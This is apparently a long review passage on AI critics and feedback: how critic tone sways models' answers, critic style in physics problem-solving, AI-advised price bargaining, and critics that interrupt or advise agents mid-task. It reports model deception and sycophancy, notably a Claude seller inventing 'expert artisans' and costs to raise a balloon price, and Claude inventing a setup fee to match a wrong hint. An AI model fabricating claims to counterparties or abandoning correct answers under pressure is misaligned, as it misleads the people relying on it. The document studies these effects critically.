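The misleading critic influences players by making false claims, but a critic's tone can also influence them. Chang and Geng (2026) tested this in *RAudit* by giving players the same criticism with either a polite, collaborative opening or a stern, commanding one. The questions asked whether a causal claim was justified, and each contained a trap, such as a hidden factor behind a correlation. The critic did not see the correct answer. Five models each answered 226 questions under each tone, giving 1,130 answers per tone.

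| Answer before and after criticism | Polite | Stern | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, then right | 418 | 369 | −49 |
| Right, then wrong | 100 | 149 | +49 |
| Wrong, then right | 154 | 188 | +34 |
| Wrong, then wrong | 458 | 424 | −34 |

The stern tone made players change their answers more often in both directions, with 49 more changes from right to wrong and 34 more from wrong to right. Players abandoned 28.8% of their right answers under stern criticism and 19.3% under polite criticism, a difference well beyond chance. Criticism still produced a net gain in right answers under both tones, of 54 when polite and 39 when stern. That difference of 15 in 1,130 could easily be noise if the answers are independent.

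The change of tone barely affected GPT-4o, whose rates of both kinds of flip moved by no more than about one percentage point. GPT-3.5 fared worst. Under the stern tone, it abandoned right answers more often, by 14.8 points, and corrected no more of its wrong ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash also lost more than it gained. Llama 3.3 70B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet changed their answers more often in both directions and ended slightly ahead. Criticism still swayed GPT-4o, however. In Chang and Geng's wider results, it gave up about 28% of its right answers under criticism and ended with fewer right answers than it started with.

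These counts depend on GPT-4o's judgment of which answers were right. When Chang and Geng had GPT-5.2 judge the same responses from the wider test, the apparent benefit of criticism disappeared for most players. Claude went from a net gain of 30 right answers to a net loss of 11, and only Llama still had a net gain. The figures on tone might also change under a stricter judge.

On mathematics problems, where the user had supplied a wrong hint, the result reversed. Polite criticism led to 88 changes from a right answer to a wrong one, and stern criticism led to 32. Corrections of wrong answers were about equal, at 49 with polite criticism and 46 with stern. Chang and Geng argue that when an answer is clearly right or wrong, a firm critic helps the player reject the hint. But the critics in their published examples differ in more than tone. In one example, Claude had correctly worked out that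 a house would cost $9,500 more than the buyer's budget. The polite critic praised the calculation, then asked whether the hint of 11,403 meant that Claude had missed a setup fee. Claude invented a fee and changed its answer. The stern critics instead point to contradictions in the player's own working. A polite critic that didn't repeat the wrong hint might have done much less harm.

### Which style of feedback helps which player

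Niarchos, Papageorgakis and colleagues (2026) test critic style more broadly, and with newer models, in *When Does Critique Improve AI-Assisted Theoretical Physics?* In their system, SCALAR, a player attempts a graduate-level physics problem, a critic responds, and a separate judge scores each attempt out of 100. They compared five instructions to the critic: adversarial, strict, pedagogical (teaching through questions), lenient, and no particular style. They ran each of three player-critic pairings 900 times across three textbook problems.

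Feedback style had a clear effect in only one pairing, with Claude Haiku 4.5 as the player and the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the critic. On the two problems where Haiku made progress, its average score was higher with pedagogical, lenient or unstyled feedback than with strict or adversarial feedback. The differences in how often it reached an acceptable solution were too small to distinguish from chance.

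The five styles gave statistically indistinguishable results when DeepSeek-R1 70B played with another copy of itself as critic, and when an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model played with the 70B model as critic. The second result counts against the rule that weaker players need gentler critics, because the 8-billion-parameter model was also weaker than its critic. The safer conclusion is that harsh feedback was not reliably best for any of the three players. Telling the player to act as an expert or a novice made no reliable difference.

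All three players improved during a run, and the 70B model's average score rose from 67.3 to 80.7. Some of this gain may come from repeated attempts, since a run stopped as soon as the judge passed a solution, and Niarchos and colleagues did not test retries without criticism. On the hardest problem, both DeepSeek models tended to stall at a score of about 63, after which further criticism did not help on average. The critics were also given the reference solution and told not to reveal it. A critic that has to find the errors itself will raise more false objections, and a player that responds well to gentle, accurate feedback may not do so when the feedback is wrong.

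## Price bargaining with a critic advising one side

Bargaining over a price has no correct answer, unlike a planning puzzle. A higher price helps the seller and hurts the buyer, so a critic can only help one of them at the other's expense. In *Improving Language Model Negotiation with Self-Play and In-Context Learning from AI Feedback*, Fu, Khot and colleagues (2023) tested a critic that advised one of two language models haggling over a balloon.

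The seller always opened at $20 and the buyer always countered with $10, so deals normally fell between those prices. After each round, the critic read the dialogue and wrote three suggestions for one player. That player started the next round with the earlier dialogue and the suggestions in its prompt. The critic was a copy of the model it advised. The opponent was always GPT-3.5, with no advice and no memory of earlier rounds.

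In one game, Claude-instant sold the balloon for $16. Its critic suggested stressing how rare and special the balloon was, building rapport, mentioning other interested buyers, and being willing to walk away. In the next round, the seller praised the balloon's "high quality latex" and the "expert artisans" behind it, claimed that $15 would not cover its costs, and got $17. The seller seems to have invented the artisans, since it had opened by describing the balloon only as good.

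Critics also suggested standard human tactics to buyers. One recommended the "flinch", a show of surprise or disappointment at a counteroffer. The buyer then said that the price was higher than expected and that another store had a similar balloon for $14. Another critic recommended silence, so the buyer typed "*pause*" before making its offer. The deal price measures whether such tactics work, but not whether the player's claims are true.

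### Models that could not use the critic

Fu and colleagues first checked by hand whether each model could play. Cohere's command model did not understand bargaining. As a seller it refused $10 and then offered to accept $8, and as a buyer it proposed $17 after the seller had agreed to $15. AI21's Jurassic-2 could bargain but ignored the critic. It sold for $11, received advice to emphasise the balloon's unique qualities and create urgency, then repeated its earlier offers and sold for $11 again. The price results below leave out both models, so they show a critic's effect only on players that could already follow advice.

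### How far the price moved

The table shows the change after one round of advice, over 500 games. The third column uses three tips drawn at random from ten that the researchers wrote in advance, instead of the critic's suggestions.

| Advised model | Seller's average price, with critic | Seller's change, with stock tips | Buyer's change, with critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | $16.26 → $17.03 (+0.77) | +0.57 | −0.5 |
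| Claude-instant | $14.74 → $15.98 (+1.24) | +1.59 | −0.2 |
| Claude v1.3 | $15.40 → $16.98 (+1.58) | +1.49 | −1.2 |
| GPT-4 | not in this comparison | not in this comparison | −3.0 |

Prices confined to a $10 range have a standard deviation of at most $5. If nearly all 500 games ended in a deal, the 95% margin of error on each change is at most about $0.62. The sellers' gains with the critic exceed that, but the two weakest buyers may not have improved. The exact sizes of the sellers' gains are less certain, because a figure caption in the same paper gives different values for the two weaker models, $1.0 and $1.7.

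Fu and colleagues conclude from the comparison with prewritten human tips that AI feedback can be about as effective as human feedback. But the tips worked about as well as the critic's feedback even though they were the same whatever had happened in the game, so having the critic read the transcript may have added little.

The experiment also lacks a control in which the player tries again without advice. The advised player could reread its previous game, and in the published example it also tried to beat its previous price. Other evidence is mixed on how much a second attempt helps by itself. In FrozenLake, rereading helped more than an untrained coach's notes. But when two copies of Gemini 2.5 Flash bargained over 20 episodes with access to their past games, their rewards mostly stayed flat (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Scaling Inference-Time Computation via Opponent Simulation*).

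Fu and colleagues then continued the advice over five rounds, with 200 runs. Claude-instant improved only once as a seller and never as a buyer, while Claude v1.3 stopped improving as a buyer after about three rounds. GPT-4 improved across all five. In their results, Fu and colleagues also describe GPT-3.5 as improving continuously, but earlier in the paper they say only GPT-4 improved over five rounds.

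As prices improved, more negotiations ended without a deal. Sellers' deal rates fell steadily over the rounds, and buyers who pushed for lower prices also lost more deals. The paper charts these rates without listing the numbers. GPT-4 got better prices and a higher deal rate than the other models. The deal rates depend on the judgement of another copy of GPT-3.5, which read the latest exchanges and decided whether the players had agreed. It was right about 90% of the time after the researchers added corrected examples to its prompt, but it was worse at recognising failed negotiations than deals.

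### When a better price is worth a lost deal

Whether the advice pays depends on the seller's reservation price, the lowest price at which selling is better than keeping the item. If a seller closes a share *q* of its negotiations at an average price *p*, and its reservation price is *r*, its average gain per negotiation is

gain = q × (p − r)

With the critic's advice, Claude v1.3's selling price rose from $15.40 to $16.98. If the balloon was worth $10 to the seller, Claude's gain per sale rose from $5.40 to $6.98, so it could lose up to 23% of its deals without reducing its total gain. That limit would be only 9% if the balloon was worth nothing to the seller, and 53% if it was worth $14. Fu and colleagues set opening prices but no reservation prices, so their results can't show whether the higher price made up for the lost deals.

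*MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (Aghazada et al., 2026) gave buyers explicit budgets, so their profit can be calculated as the budget minus the price, or zero without a deal. It compared ordinary prompting with a rigid schedule that raised the buyer's offer from half its budget to all of it.

| Buyer | Deal rate, ordinary → rigid | Profit per attempt, ordinary → rigid |
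|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 99.6% → 50.4% | 22.5 → 25.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 99.8% → 67.1% | 6.1 → 40.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 100% → 12.2% | 14.4 → 6.3 |

Sonnet's profit rose greatly even though it lost a third of its deals, because it had been paying nearly its whole budget. DeepSeek lost so many deals that its profit fell by more than half. In a third method, Oh and colleagues put a scoring formula in the buyer's prompt and used no critic. All three models earned more than under ordinary prompting while still closing over 99% of deals.

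The average price of completed deals can be misleading, as the average Wordle score was when it excluded aborted games. Under the rigid schedule, GPT-5.1's average price fell from 278.6 to 184.7. But the published figures imply that the average budget in its completed deals also fell, from about 301 to 234, so most of the apparent saving came from closing deals on cheaper goods.

### Changing the reward instead of adding a critic

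Fu and colleagues' critic advised one party, so it succeeded partly by making the other worse off. *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games* (Liao, Tomlin and Klein, 2024) used no critic and varied how much each player's reward depended on the other's result. In its game, Deal or No Deal, two copies of GPT-3.5 divide a pool of books, hats and balls that the two copies value differently. After talking, each privately submits a list of the items it wants. If the two lists do not add up to the pool, both score zero.

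If *X* is the value of a player's own items and *Y* the value of its partner's, the player's reward is

R = X + λY

The game is cooperative when λ = 1 and strictly competitive when λ = −1. When λ = 0, each player is scored only on its own items, but both still lose if they fail to agree. The model played 500 games against itself, trained on the dialogues that scored above average, and repeated this up to ten times.

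With λ = 0, the model's average score against itself rose from 0.4 to 5.8, and the share of games ending in agreement rose from 6.8% to 96.4%. Dividing score by agreement rate gives about 6 points per completed deal both before and after training, so the model had mainly learned to complete deals. Its average score against people rose from 0.8 to 4.9, but its score in games that ended in agreement showed no upward trend. In the cooperative version, its score against itself rose from 0.7 to 12.1, and points per deal seem to have risen too, from roughly 10 to 13.

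Under strict competition (λ = −1), the model learned to submit the items its opponent should receive instead of its own. The two submissions still add up correctly if the opponent does the same, so this worked only when the model played against itself. It did not improve against GPT-4, and about 95% of preliminary games with people ended without agreement. In this setting, a failed deal scores zero, which is better than any deal that favours the opponent, so the losing side has no reason to agree.

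Deal rates rose in Liao and colleagues' main experiments but fell in Fu and colleagues', probably because the models differed in how easily they could already reach deals and in the feedback they received. In Liao and colleagues' harder game, GPT-3.5 almost never completed a deal at first, and every failure scored zero. In Fu and colleagues' balloon game, the players could already reach deals, and the critic's task was to help one of them get a better price.

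### Coaches and newer models

*NegotiationGym* by Mangla, Hokamp and colleagues (2025) is the closest later repeat. In it, GPT-4o models negotiate over a laptop, and after each of 20 negotiations a coach adds one sentence of strategy to the prompt of the buyer, the seller, both or neither. When negotiations could last up to 20 turns, they all ended in a deal. Coaching clearly helped the buyer but helped the seller only marginally. This differs from the result for the weaker models of 2023, which improved more as sellers, but is consistent with the result for GPT-4, whose price moved by $3 when it was the buyer.

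Every version had some failed negotiations under the ten-turn limit. Coaching only the seller left the most value unclaimed, while coaching both sides produced the fewest failures. Mangla and colleagues describe the faster agreements as emergent because the players did not know the turn limit. But the coach's prompt included an instruction to focus on reaching a deal faster after a failure, which may explain part of the effect. Chance may also contribute, since each version had only 20 negotiations.

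*METRO* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used Fu and colleagues' method as a baseline for buyers haggling over Craigslist goods. Against simulated sellers, AI feedback raised the deal rate from 18.5% to 32.5%, and a measure of how good the price was for the buyer rose from 0.154 to 0.231. Both measures also rose in a study with five human participants. Here advice improved both price and deal rate, perhaps because the unadvised buyer closed so few deals. In a second task, persuading simulated people to donate to charity, the success rate was about the same with feedback (61.5%) as without it (62.0%).

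The same contrast appears in training without a critic. In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026) trained small Qwen3 models to imitate a stronger bargainer. Before training, the 8-billion-parameter buyer closed only 53.5% of possible deals against GPT-4.1. Imitation raised both its deal rate and its share of the surplus (the gap between the two sides' reservation prices). The 14-billion-parameter seller closed 97.3% before training but only 49.3% after imitation. Although its share of the surplus in completed deals rose from 39.4% to at most 68%, its average take per negotiation fell from about 38% of the surplus to no more than 34%. Further training, with a reward that gave nothing for walking away, restored the seller's deal rate but erased its gain in share.

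Stronger models can avoid the trade-off between getting a better price and closing more deals. In 15,000 negotiations among five models, Bergemann and colleagues found that o3 had both the largest share of the surplus and the highest deal rate, whether buying or selling. As a seller, it opened at about three times its reservation price, then conceded quickly enough to close 95.6% of possible deals. Gemini 2.5 Flash conceded fastest as a buyer and had the smallest share of the surplus and the lowest deal rate in that role.

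A third of those negotiations had no price acceptable to both sides, so the right outcome was no deal. As the buyer, o3 still got GPT-4.1 to sell at a loss in 11.5% of these cases. A falling deal rate can therefore mean that a player has become too greedy or that it has learned to refuse bad deals, and the balloon game can't distinguish between the two.

Developers can also train a model directly on the outcome of price bargaining, because it is easy to measure. *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports that a 30-billion-parameter model trained on economic results gained more than twice the surplus of much larger models, including GPT-5.4.

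Advice can make people more selective too. In *Choose Your Agent* (2026), human negotiators who used an AI advisor accepted 40.3% of offers, compared with 49.8% for those who had access to it but did not use it. Since people chose whether to use the advisor, more selective negotiators may have been more likely to consult it. Users of an AI coach showed no significant difference.

A model can also advise both sides, provided there is more to negotiate than price. In *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes*, Yang and Nyarko (2026) had pairs of people negotiate the sale of a web domain. After a pair reached a deal, a model interviewed each side confidentially and proposed new terms. These replaced the original deal only if both sides accepted, so neither side risked losing the sale by asking for better terms. Pairs adopted the proposal 87% of the time.

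## Critics that interrupt or advise agents during a task

A critic that advises an agent during a task can spoil an attempt already under way, a risk the balloon games avoided by giving the critic's advice only between rounds. Vasudev and colleagues found that, on two of their three benchmarks, a critic that intervened mid-task caused at least as many episodes to fail as it saved from failure.

### An alarm with no advice

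Vasudev and colleagues trained a small critic, with 0.6 billion parameters, to read an episode in progress and estimate the probability that the player will fail. They collected 7,636 steps from earlier runs and labelled each step with the final result of its episode. The critic therefore learned to recognise episodes that end badly, not to find the step that went wrong.

When the estimate exceeds 60%, the system intervenes in one of two ways. *Rollback* undoes the player's last action and lets it try again. *Append* leaves the action in place and adds a message that the critic "predicts this action may lead to task failure", with a request to reconsider. The message doesn't identify an error or suggest an alternative. Each episode allows 15 actions and three interventions.

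The critic's AUROC on new tasks was 0.94, compared with 0.50 for guessing. AUROC measures only how well a critic ranks failing cases above successful ones, so a critic with a high AUROC can still interrupt far too often if all its estimates are too high. The test sample is also effectively smaller than 1,372 steps, because those steps come from only 21 tasks and all steps in an episode share one label.

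Vasudev and colleagues tested four variants, using each intervention with the critic's raw estimates and with calibrated ones, adjusted to correct overconfidence. The tests covered 100 HotPotQA questions, which require facts from several articles, 30 GAIA tasks, which involve web browsing and other tools, and 202 household chores in the text game ALFWorld. The critic was trained on the first two benchmarks but not on ALFWorld. The table shows the player's success rate without the critic, followed by the range across the four variants.

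| Player | HotPotQA | GAIA | ALFWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B | 57.0% → 49.7–54.7% | 18.9% → 8.9–14.5% | 5.8% → 6.9–8.6% |
| GLM-4.7 | 70.3% → 66.7–70.3% | 34.4% → 23.3–31.1% | 14.7% → 13.4–15.8% |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0% → 34.7–38.5% | 46.7% → 12.2–16.7% | 16.1% → 15.3–16.6% |

No variant beat the unaided player on HotPotQA or GAIA. Even with the best variant, MiniMax scored about 26 points lower on HotPotQA and 30 points lower on GAIA. The GAIA test had 30 tasks, enough to reliably detect only differences of about 12 points or more. The other two players' smaller losses on GAIA could therefore be chance, but MiniMax's loss is too large for that.

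The best result is a 2.8-point gain for Qwen on ALFWorld, using raw estimates and appended warnings. Its p-value is 0.014, apparently uncorrected for the four variants tried. The correction Vasudev and colleagues describe would require a p-value of 0.0125 or lower for the best of four, so the gain would narrowly miss significance. They treat the gain as evidence of the effect's direction, not as a precise estimate of its size.

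### When recoveries outnumber disruptions

A *recovery* is a task that the player fails alone but completes with the critic, and a *disruption* is the reverse. Let *p* be the player's failure rate without the critic, *r* the share of those failures that the critic turns into successes, and *d* the share of successes that it turns into failures. Recoveries then make up *p* × *r* of all tasks and disruptions make up (1 − *p*) × *d*, so

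change in success = p × r − (1 − p) × d

The critic helps only if the first term is larger than the second. Adding *p* × *d* to both sides of that inequality and dividing by *r* + *d* gives the rule

p > d / (r + d)

If the critic is as likely to save a failing run as to spoil a good one, it helps only players that fail more than half the time. If it is twice as likely to spoil a good run as to save a failing one, it helps only those that fail more than two-thirds of the time.

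Vasudev and colleagues propose running a small pilot to estimate the three quantities before using a critic. In their pilot, Qwen attempted 50 ALFWorld tasks and failed 89% of the time. The critic recovered 12% of the failures and disrupted 56% of the successes. The threshold is therefore

0.56 / (0.12 + 0.56) = 0.82

which is below 0.89, so the critic should help. The expected gain is

0.89 × 0.12 − 0.11 × 0.56 = 0.107 − 0.062 = 0.045

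or about 4.5 points. The pilot measured 4.7 points for rollback, and the difference is rounding. On all 202 tasks, rollback gained 2.1 points at best.

The pilot was too small to support firm conclusions. Its percentages are consistent with 150 runs (three per task), in which Qwen succeeded 16 times alone and the critic disrupted nine of those successes. Even if the runs were independent, a 95% interval for the disruption rate would be about 33% to 77%. The recovery rate is also uncertain. At the low end of its interval, about 7.5%, the threshold would rise to 0.88 and leave almost no margin.

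The rule also adds no information when *p*, *r* and *d* all come from the same pilot, because comparing *p* with the threshold then always gives the same answer as comparing success with and without the critic. It can predict something new only if *r* and *d* stay the same on tasks with a different failure rate. Vasudev and colleagues did not test this across different kinds of task and expect it to be unreliable.

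Some recoveries and disruptions are just luck, because a player may succeed on one run and fail on the next. Qwen would have scored 68% on HotPotQA instead of 57% if the better of two unaided runs had been picked for each question. So on about 11 questions in 100, a second run succeeds where the first failed, and on about as many it fails where the first succeeded. Counted as recoveries and disruptions, these changes would give rates of 26% and 19% with no critic.

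The paper's counts are inconsistent as well. An appendix that pools HotPotQA and GAIA lists 66 recoveries and 31 disruptions for Qwen, which would mean that Qwen's success rate rose, but it fell on both benchmarks. For MiniMax, the appendix lists 61 recoveries and 62 disruptions, while the main text gives 7.3 disruptions per recovery. The ratio in the text fits the main results better. With the published recovery rate of 12%, it implies about 4 recoveries and 31 disruptions per 100 HotPotQA questions, a net loss close to the measured one.

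### How a player loses a correct answer

Every HotPotQA loss that Vasudev and colleagues examined began with an interruption in the first two steps, on a question the player would have answered at once without the critic. One question asked which star of the sitcom *Roseanne* appears in *Scream 2*. Qwen immediately had the right answer, Laurie Metcalf, but the critic interrupted, so Qwen started a search. The search triggered another interruption, and Qwen ran out of steps without answering. MiniMax was especially prone to this, and the share of its HotPotQA episodes that ended without an answer rose from 3.3% to 46.1%.

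Interruptions helped when the player's first answer was a poor guess. For example, when Qwen was asked whether Nick Carter or Brady Seals had released more solo albums, it first answered Carter. After three interruptions, Qwen looked it up and correctly answered Seals.

In use, the critic raised many more false alarms than its AUROC of 0.98 for Qwen would suggest. In one run of 100 HotPotQA questions, Qwen could solve 58 alone, but the critic interrupted it at least three times on 78. Qwen would have failed at most 42 of those 78, so the critic interrupted it at least three times on at least 36 questions it could have solved alone. The 60% cut-off may have been too low, or the critic may tend to score episodes that already contain an interruption as failing. Either way, the experiment shows that accuracy on recorded episodes doesn't guarantee accuracy in use. It is weaker evidence that a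 critic with few false alarms in use would do harm.

Vasudev and colleagues attribute MiniMax's collapse partly to the number of interruptions. Calibration reduced interruptions from 2.50 to 0.73 per task for GLM, but only from 2.78 to 2.71 for MiniMax. However, under rollback, GLM matched its unaided HotPotQA score even with uncalibrated estimates, when it was interrupted about as often as MiniMax. GLM and MiniMax must therefore differ mainly in how they respond to interruptions.

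Even a correct alarm may be unnecessary, because players often notice and fix their own mistakes. Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *When to Intervene?*, studied 1,403 errors in 1,259 recorded episodes of models using computers and websites. In one episode, the player typed an airport code into the browser's address bar instead of the departure field, noticed the mistake and reopened the airline's site. Players resolved 725 of the errors (52%) without help, often within a few steps. The share was 55% in desktop and browser tasks and 33% in a separate set of web tasks, where the records lacked screenshots. A player can still fail the task after fixing an error.

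Duan and colleagues therefore recommend intervening only when the player is unlikely to fix the error itself, and they built a model to predict when that is the case. It improved on the best existing method by 9% on a standard accuracy measure. Better prediction should reduce needless interruptions, but it does not improve the help given.

### Random interruptions, larger critics and a perfect predictor

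To see whether the critic chose its moments well, Vasudev and colleagues replaced it with simple rules for Qwen on HotPotQA, using rollback throughout.

| When the system interrupts | Success |
|---|---|
| Never | 57.0% |
| At random, on 20% of steps | 48.3% |
| At random, on 50% of steps | 41.7% |
| At random, as often as the critic | 49.0% |
| Only after step 5 | 53.0% |
| When the critic's estimate exceeds 60% | 51.0% |
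| When the critic's estimate exceeds 70% | 54.0% |

At its usual cut-off, the critic beat random interruptions at the same rate by only two points, which is well within chance for 100 questions. The same variant scored 54.7% in the main experiment, so its true advantage could be somewhat larger. By contrast, the veto that Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues built did beat random vetoes at the same rate. Their veto responded to a specific fault, a step that had silently failed, while this critic responded to a general judgement that things were going badly.

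Simply waiting until after step 5 to interrupt worked about as well as using the critic. Vasudev and colleagues recommend never interrupting in the first two steps, but delaying does not always help. On ALFWorld, late rollbacks lowered Qwen's success rate from 5.8% to 4.3%, and late warnings left it unchanged.

Four larger critics, each with 14 billion parameters, predicted failure less well than the small critic, probably because the training data covered too few kinds of task. Their AUROCs ranged from 0.75 to 0.93, compared with 0.94 for the small critic. Vasudev and colleagues used only the small critic to intervene, so they did not test whether a larger one would give more useful help.

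They also estimated what a perfect predictor could achieve by counting only interventions in episodes that the player would otherwise have failed. This makes *d* zero, so the gain is *p* × *r*. On HotPotQA, the gain was 7.7 points for Qwen, 4.7 for GLM and 4.0 for MiniMax. Always choosing the better of two finished runs would have gained 11.0, 6.7 and 11.0 points respectively, but that requires a second run and a judge that makes no mistakes.

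These ceilings apply to a critic that can only undo a step or issue a warning. They imply recovery rates between 11% and 18%. Better advice could raise those rates, but a longer message is not enough. When the player's own model wrote an explanation to replace the fixed warning, Qwen's success rate rose from 49.7% to 54.0%, still below the 57.0% it achieved unaided, while MiniMax's fell from 36.7% to 24.7%.

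### Critics trained to give useful advice

Other researchers have trained critics to explain what is wrong and what to do next. *The Lighthouse of Language* (Yang, Ye and colleagues, NeurIPS 2025) presents Critique-Guided Improvement, in which the critic gives feedback at every step, before the player acts. The player proposes five possible actions. The critic receives the task, the history and the proposals, and assesses whether each action advances the task, whether it is allowed, and whether it wastes effort. It grades each proposal from "Excellent" to "Very Poor" and suggests improvements. The player then chooses its final action.

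Yang and colleagues had GPT-4 criticise proposed actions while consulting an expert's solution to the same task. They kept only the critiques from episodes that ended in full success, and trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model to imitate them. Once trained, the critic doesn't need the expert's solution. The table gives average scores for a player, also an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, on WebShop (a simulated online shop), ScienceWorld (school science experiments in text) and TextCraft (making Minecraft items from recipes).

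| Critic | Original player | Player trained on expert episodes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.7 | 51.7 |
| The player itself | 10.2 | 34.1 |
| GPT-4o | 32.3 | 54.0 |
| Trained 8-billion-parameter critic | 61.4 | 62.2 |

The trained critic did far better than GPT-4o with the original player, but its lead shrank to 8 points with the better player. Yang and colleagues then trained the original player to use the critic's comments. After three rounds, its average reached 74.2, compared with 58.2 after three rounds of training on its own successes without a critic. Learning to use criticism seems essential here, since the average after the first round was 50.4 instead of 68.5 when they left out the examples that pair a critique with the player's revised action.

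Players changed their proposed actions most often in the first fifth of an episode, which is also when interruptions were harmful in Vasudev and colleagues' experiment. Early criticism is therefore not harmful in itself. The gains on ScienceWorld may be overstated because, according to the paper, the 350 training simulations came from the benchmark's test set, and some could overlap with the 200 evaluation tasks.

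Running a critic at every step of a long task takes a lot of compute. In *Steer, Don't Solve*, Gandhi, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained critics that advise coding agents only once every five or ten steps. The critic reads the task, the agent's work so far and its own earlier feedback, and checks for 12 kinds of error, such as repeating a failed command. It gives general guidance but no code or commands. The researchers first trained it to imitate Claude Opus 4.6, then trained it on pairs of its own critiques that another model had ranked for correctness and clarity.

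The agents had to fix 500 real software faults, and their fixes were checked with hidden tests. The trained critics raised the success rates of six different agents by 5.6 to 16.0 percentage points. An untrained critic with 4 billion parameters raised the success rate of one agent, Qwen3-32B, only from 8.8% to 10.2%. Using Claude Opus 4.6 as the critic raised it to 26.8% but increased the cost per task from $0.05 to $0.28. In some cases a small critic lowered the cost by shortening the work, for one agent from $0.07 to $0.03.

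Both methods teach the critic to write what a stronger model considers good criticism. Polezhaev and colleagues instead rewarded their critic, Caddie, according to the results of its advice. During training, they stopped an unchanging player partway through an episode and had the critic write 16 different pieces of advice. The player continued from that point once with each piece, and the critic learned to favour the advice that led to success. The reward therefore directly measures whether advice is useful, but the method requires an environment that can return to an earlier state many times.

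In use, the player decides when to call the critic, although its instructions strongly encourage it to do so at least once. The player and critic were both Qwen3-4B models.

| Critic | MuSiQue, passages supplied | MuSiQue, Wikipedia search | ALFWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.6% | 10.4% | 23.8% |
| Untrained Qwen3-4B | 23.3% | 16.1% | 20.2% |
| Untrained Kimi K3 | 29.1% | 19.2% | 30.2% |
| Trained Qwen3-4B | 46.9% | 21.1% | 49.7% |

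The untrained Qwen3-4B critic is the most useful comparison because it had the same size, instructions and opportunities to comment as the trained critic. Training the critic more than doubled the player's success on ALFWorld. On MuSiQue, whose questions need evidence from several passages, training also more than doubled success when the passages were supplied, but added only 5 points with Wikipedia search.

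The kind of advice that helped also depended on the player. On DeepDive, a set of difficult web-search questions, the small player tended to stop too early, so it benefited most from suggestions about what to search for. The larger Qwen3.8-27B tended to keep searching, so it benefited most from advice to answer with the evidence it already had. A critic trained on MuSiQue with supplied passages lowered the larger player's success on DeepDive from 48.8% to 44.5%, while one trained with Wikipedia search left it about the same, at 49.8%.

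### Whether trained critics escape the rule

The rule also applies to trained critics, because any critic that speaks during an episode has a recovery rate and a disruption rate. Training can change only the values in the rule. The results for trained critics show how far they raised the recovery rate, *r*. Disruptions can only reduce the gain, so the gain is at most *p* × *r*, and *r* must be at least the gain divided by *p*.

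| Critic and player | Task | Success without → with critic | Lowest possible recovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vasudev and colleagues, Qwen-3-8B | ALFWorld | 5.8% → 8.6% | 3% |
| Polezhaev and colleagues, Qwen3-4B | ALFWorld | 23.8% → 49.7% | 34% |
| Polezhaev and colleagues, Kimi K3 | MuSiQue, passages supplied | 38.6% → 51.0% | 20% |
| Yang and colleagues, original Llama 3 | TextCraft | 10% → 59% | 54% |
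| Yang and colleagues, trained Llama 3 | TextCraft | 46% → 56% | 19% |

The trained critics recovered at least 19% to 54% of failures, compared with 12% in the ALFWorld pilot. Vasudev and colleagues argue that *r* and *d* depend mostly on the player and less on the critic's accuracy. That may hold for critics that only give a warning. But the same Qwen3-4B player succeeded on 20.2% of ALFWorld games with an untrained critic and 49.7% with a trained one, so the content of the advice can matter a great deal.

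There is less evidence on how often critics disrupt runs that would have succeeded, because most of these tasks have high failure rates, so disruptions have little effect on the overall success rate. The player in Polezhaev and colleagues' ALFWorld test failed 76% of games alone. A critic that recovered 34% of those failures would slightly raise the success rate even if it ruined every success. If the player failed only 10% of games, the same critic would have to disrupt fewer than 4% of good runs to raise the success rate.

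The few results with more successful players are mixed. In WebShop, Yang and colleagues' trained player averaged 76.1 alone, 55.7 with GPT-4o as critic and 74.7 with the trained critic. The trained critic avoided most of the damage but didn't improve the score. In a set of 20 airline customer-service tasks, Qwen3.8-27B succeeded 74.4% of the time alone. An untrained Kimi K3 critic lowered this to 62.5%, so it must have disrupted at least 16% of the runs that would otherwise have succeeded. Polezhaev and colleagues' two trained critics raised it to 75.6% and 78.1%, gains too small to mean much on 20 tasks. Training seems to lower *d*, but these studies don't show that it does so enough for a critic to help a player that already does well.

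Bad timing can also cancel the benefit of training a critic. In one test on MuSiQue, Polezhaev and colleagues had their trained critic give advice at a fixed step instead of when the player called it. The player succeeded on 17.8% of questions with advice at step 3, 30.9% with advice at step 4, and 21.6% with no critic. Letting the player choose when to call the critic removes the need to find the right step in advance, but it did not always work better. With Qwen3.8-27B and Wikipedia search, advice from one critic at step 4 led to 25.9% success, compared with 19.1% when the player could call it once.

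A critic can also become outdated as the player improves. Polezhaev and colleagues trained the Qwen3-4B player itself on MuSiQue until it stopped improving, at 49.7%. The critic they had trained with the original player then added only 2 points, while a new critic trained with the improved player added 14.

### Using criticism to train the player

*No More Stale Feedback* avoids outdated advice by training the critic and the player together. After reading a finished attempt and its official score, the critic writes eight separate critiques, and the player makes a new attempt with each. The player learns from the scores of its new attempts, and the critic learns from the improvement that each critique brought. If the score was *s* before a critique and *s′* after it, the critic's reward is

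ln((1.1 − s) / (1.1 − s′))

This adjustment rewards the critic more for progress when the player is already close to a perfect score of 1. An improvement from 0.90 to 0.95 earns 0.29, while one from 0.10 to 0.15 earns only 0.05. Without it, the critic would earn as much for an easy gain on a bad attempt as for finding the last fault in a good one.

Qwen3-4B averaged 77.9 across four tasks after this training, compared with 70.6 after reinforcement learning from scores alone. When the critic stayed fixed while the player trained, the player scored lower than it did with no critic on both ALFWorld (85.8 against 87.5) and ScienceWorld (68.6 against 79.1). Unlike the balloon games, the experiment also tested retrying without a critique. Late in training, this raised WebShop scores by 0.2 points on average, compared with 7.5 points for retrying with a critique. The method increased training time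 by 11% to 25%.

A critic that reads the official score doesn't have to predict failure. It is also told to return "none" after a perfect attempt, so it has little chance to spoil a success. Vasudev and colleagues could only simulate these conditions with their perfect predictor, and this critic can recover more failures because it gives advice. It can read a score in training because someone has already supplied a way to score each attempt, but an agent working on a new task usually has no such score to show its critic.

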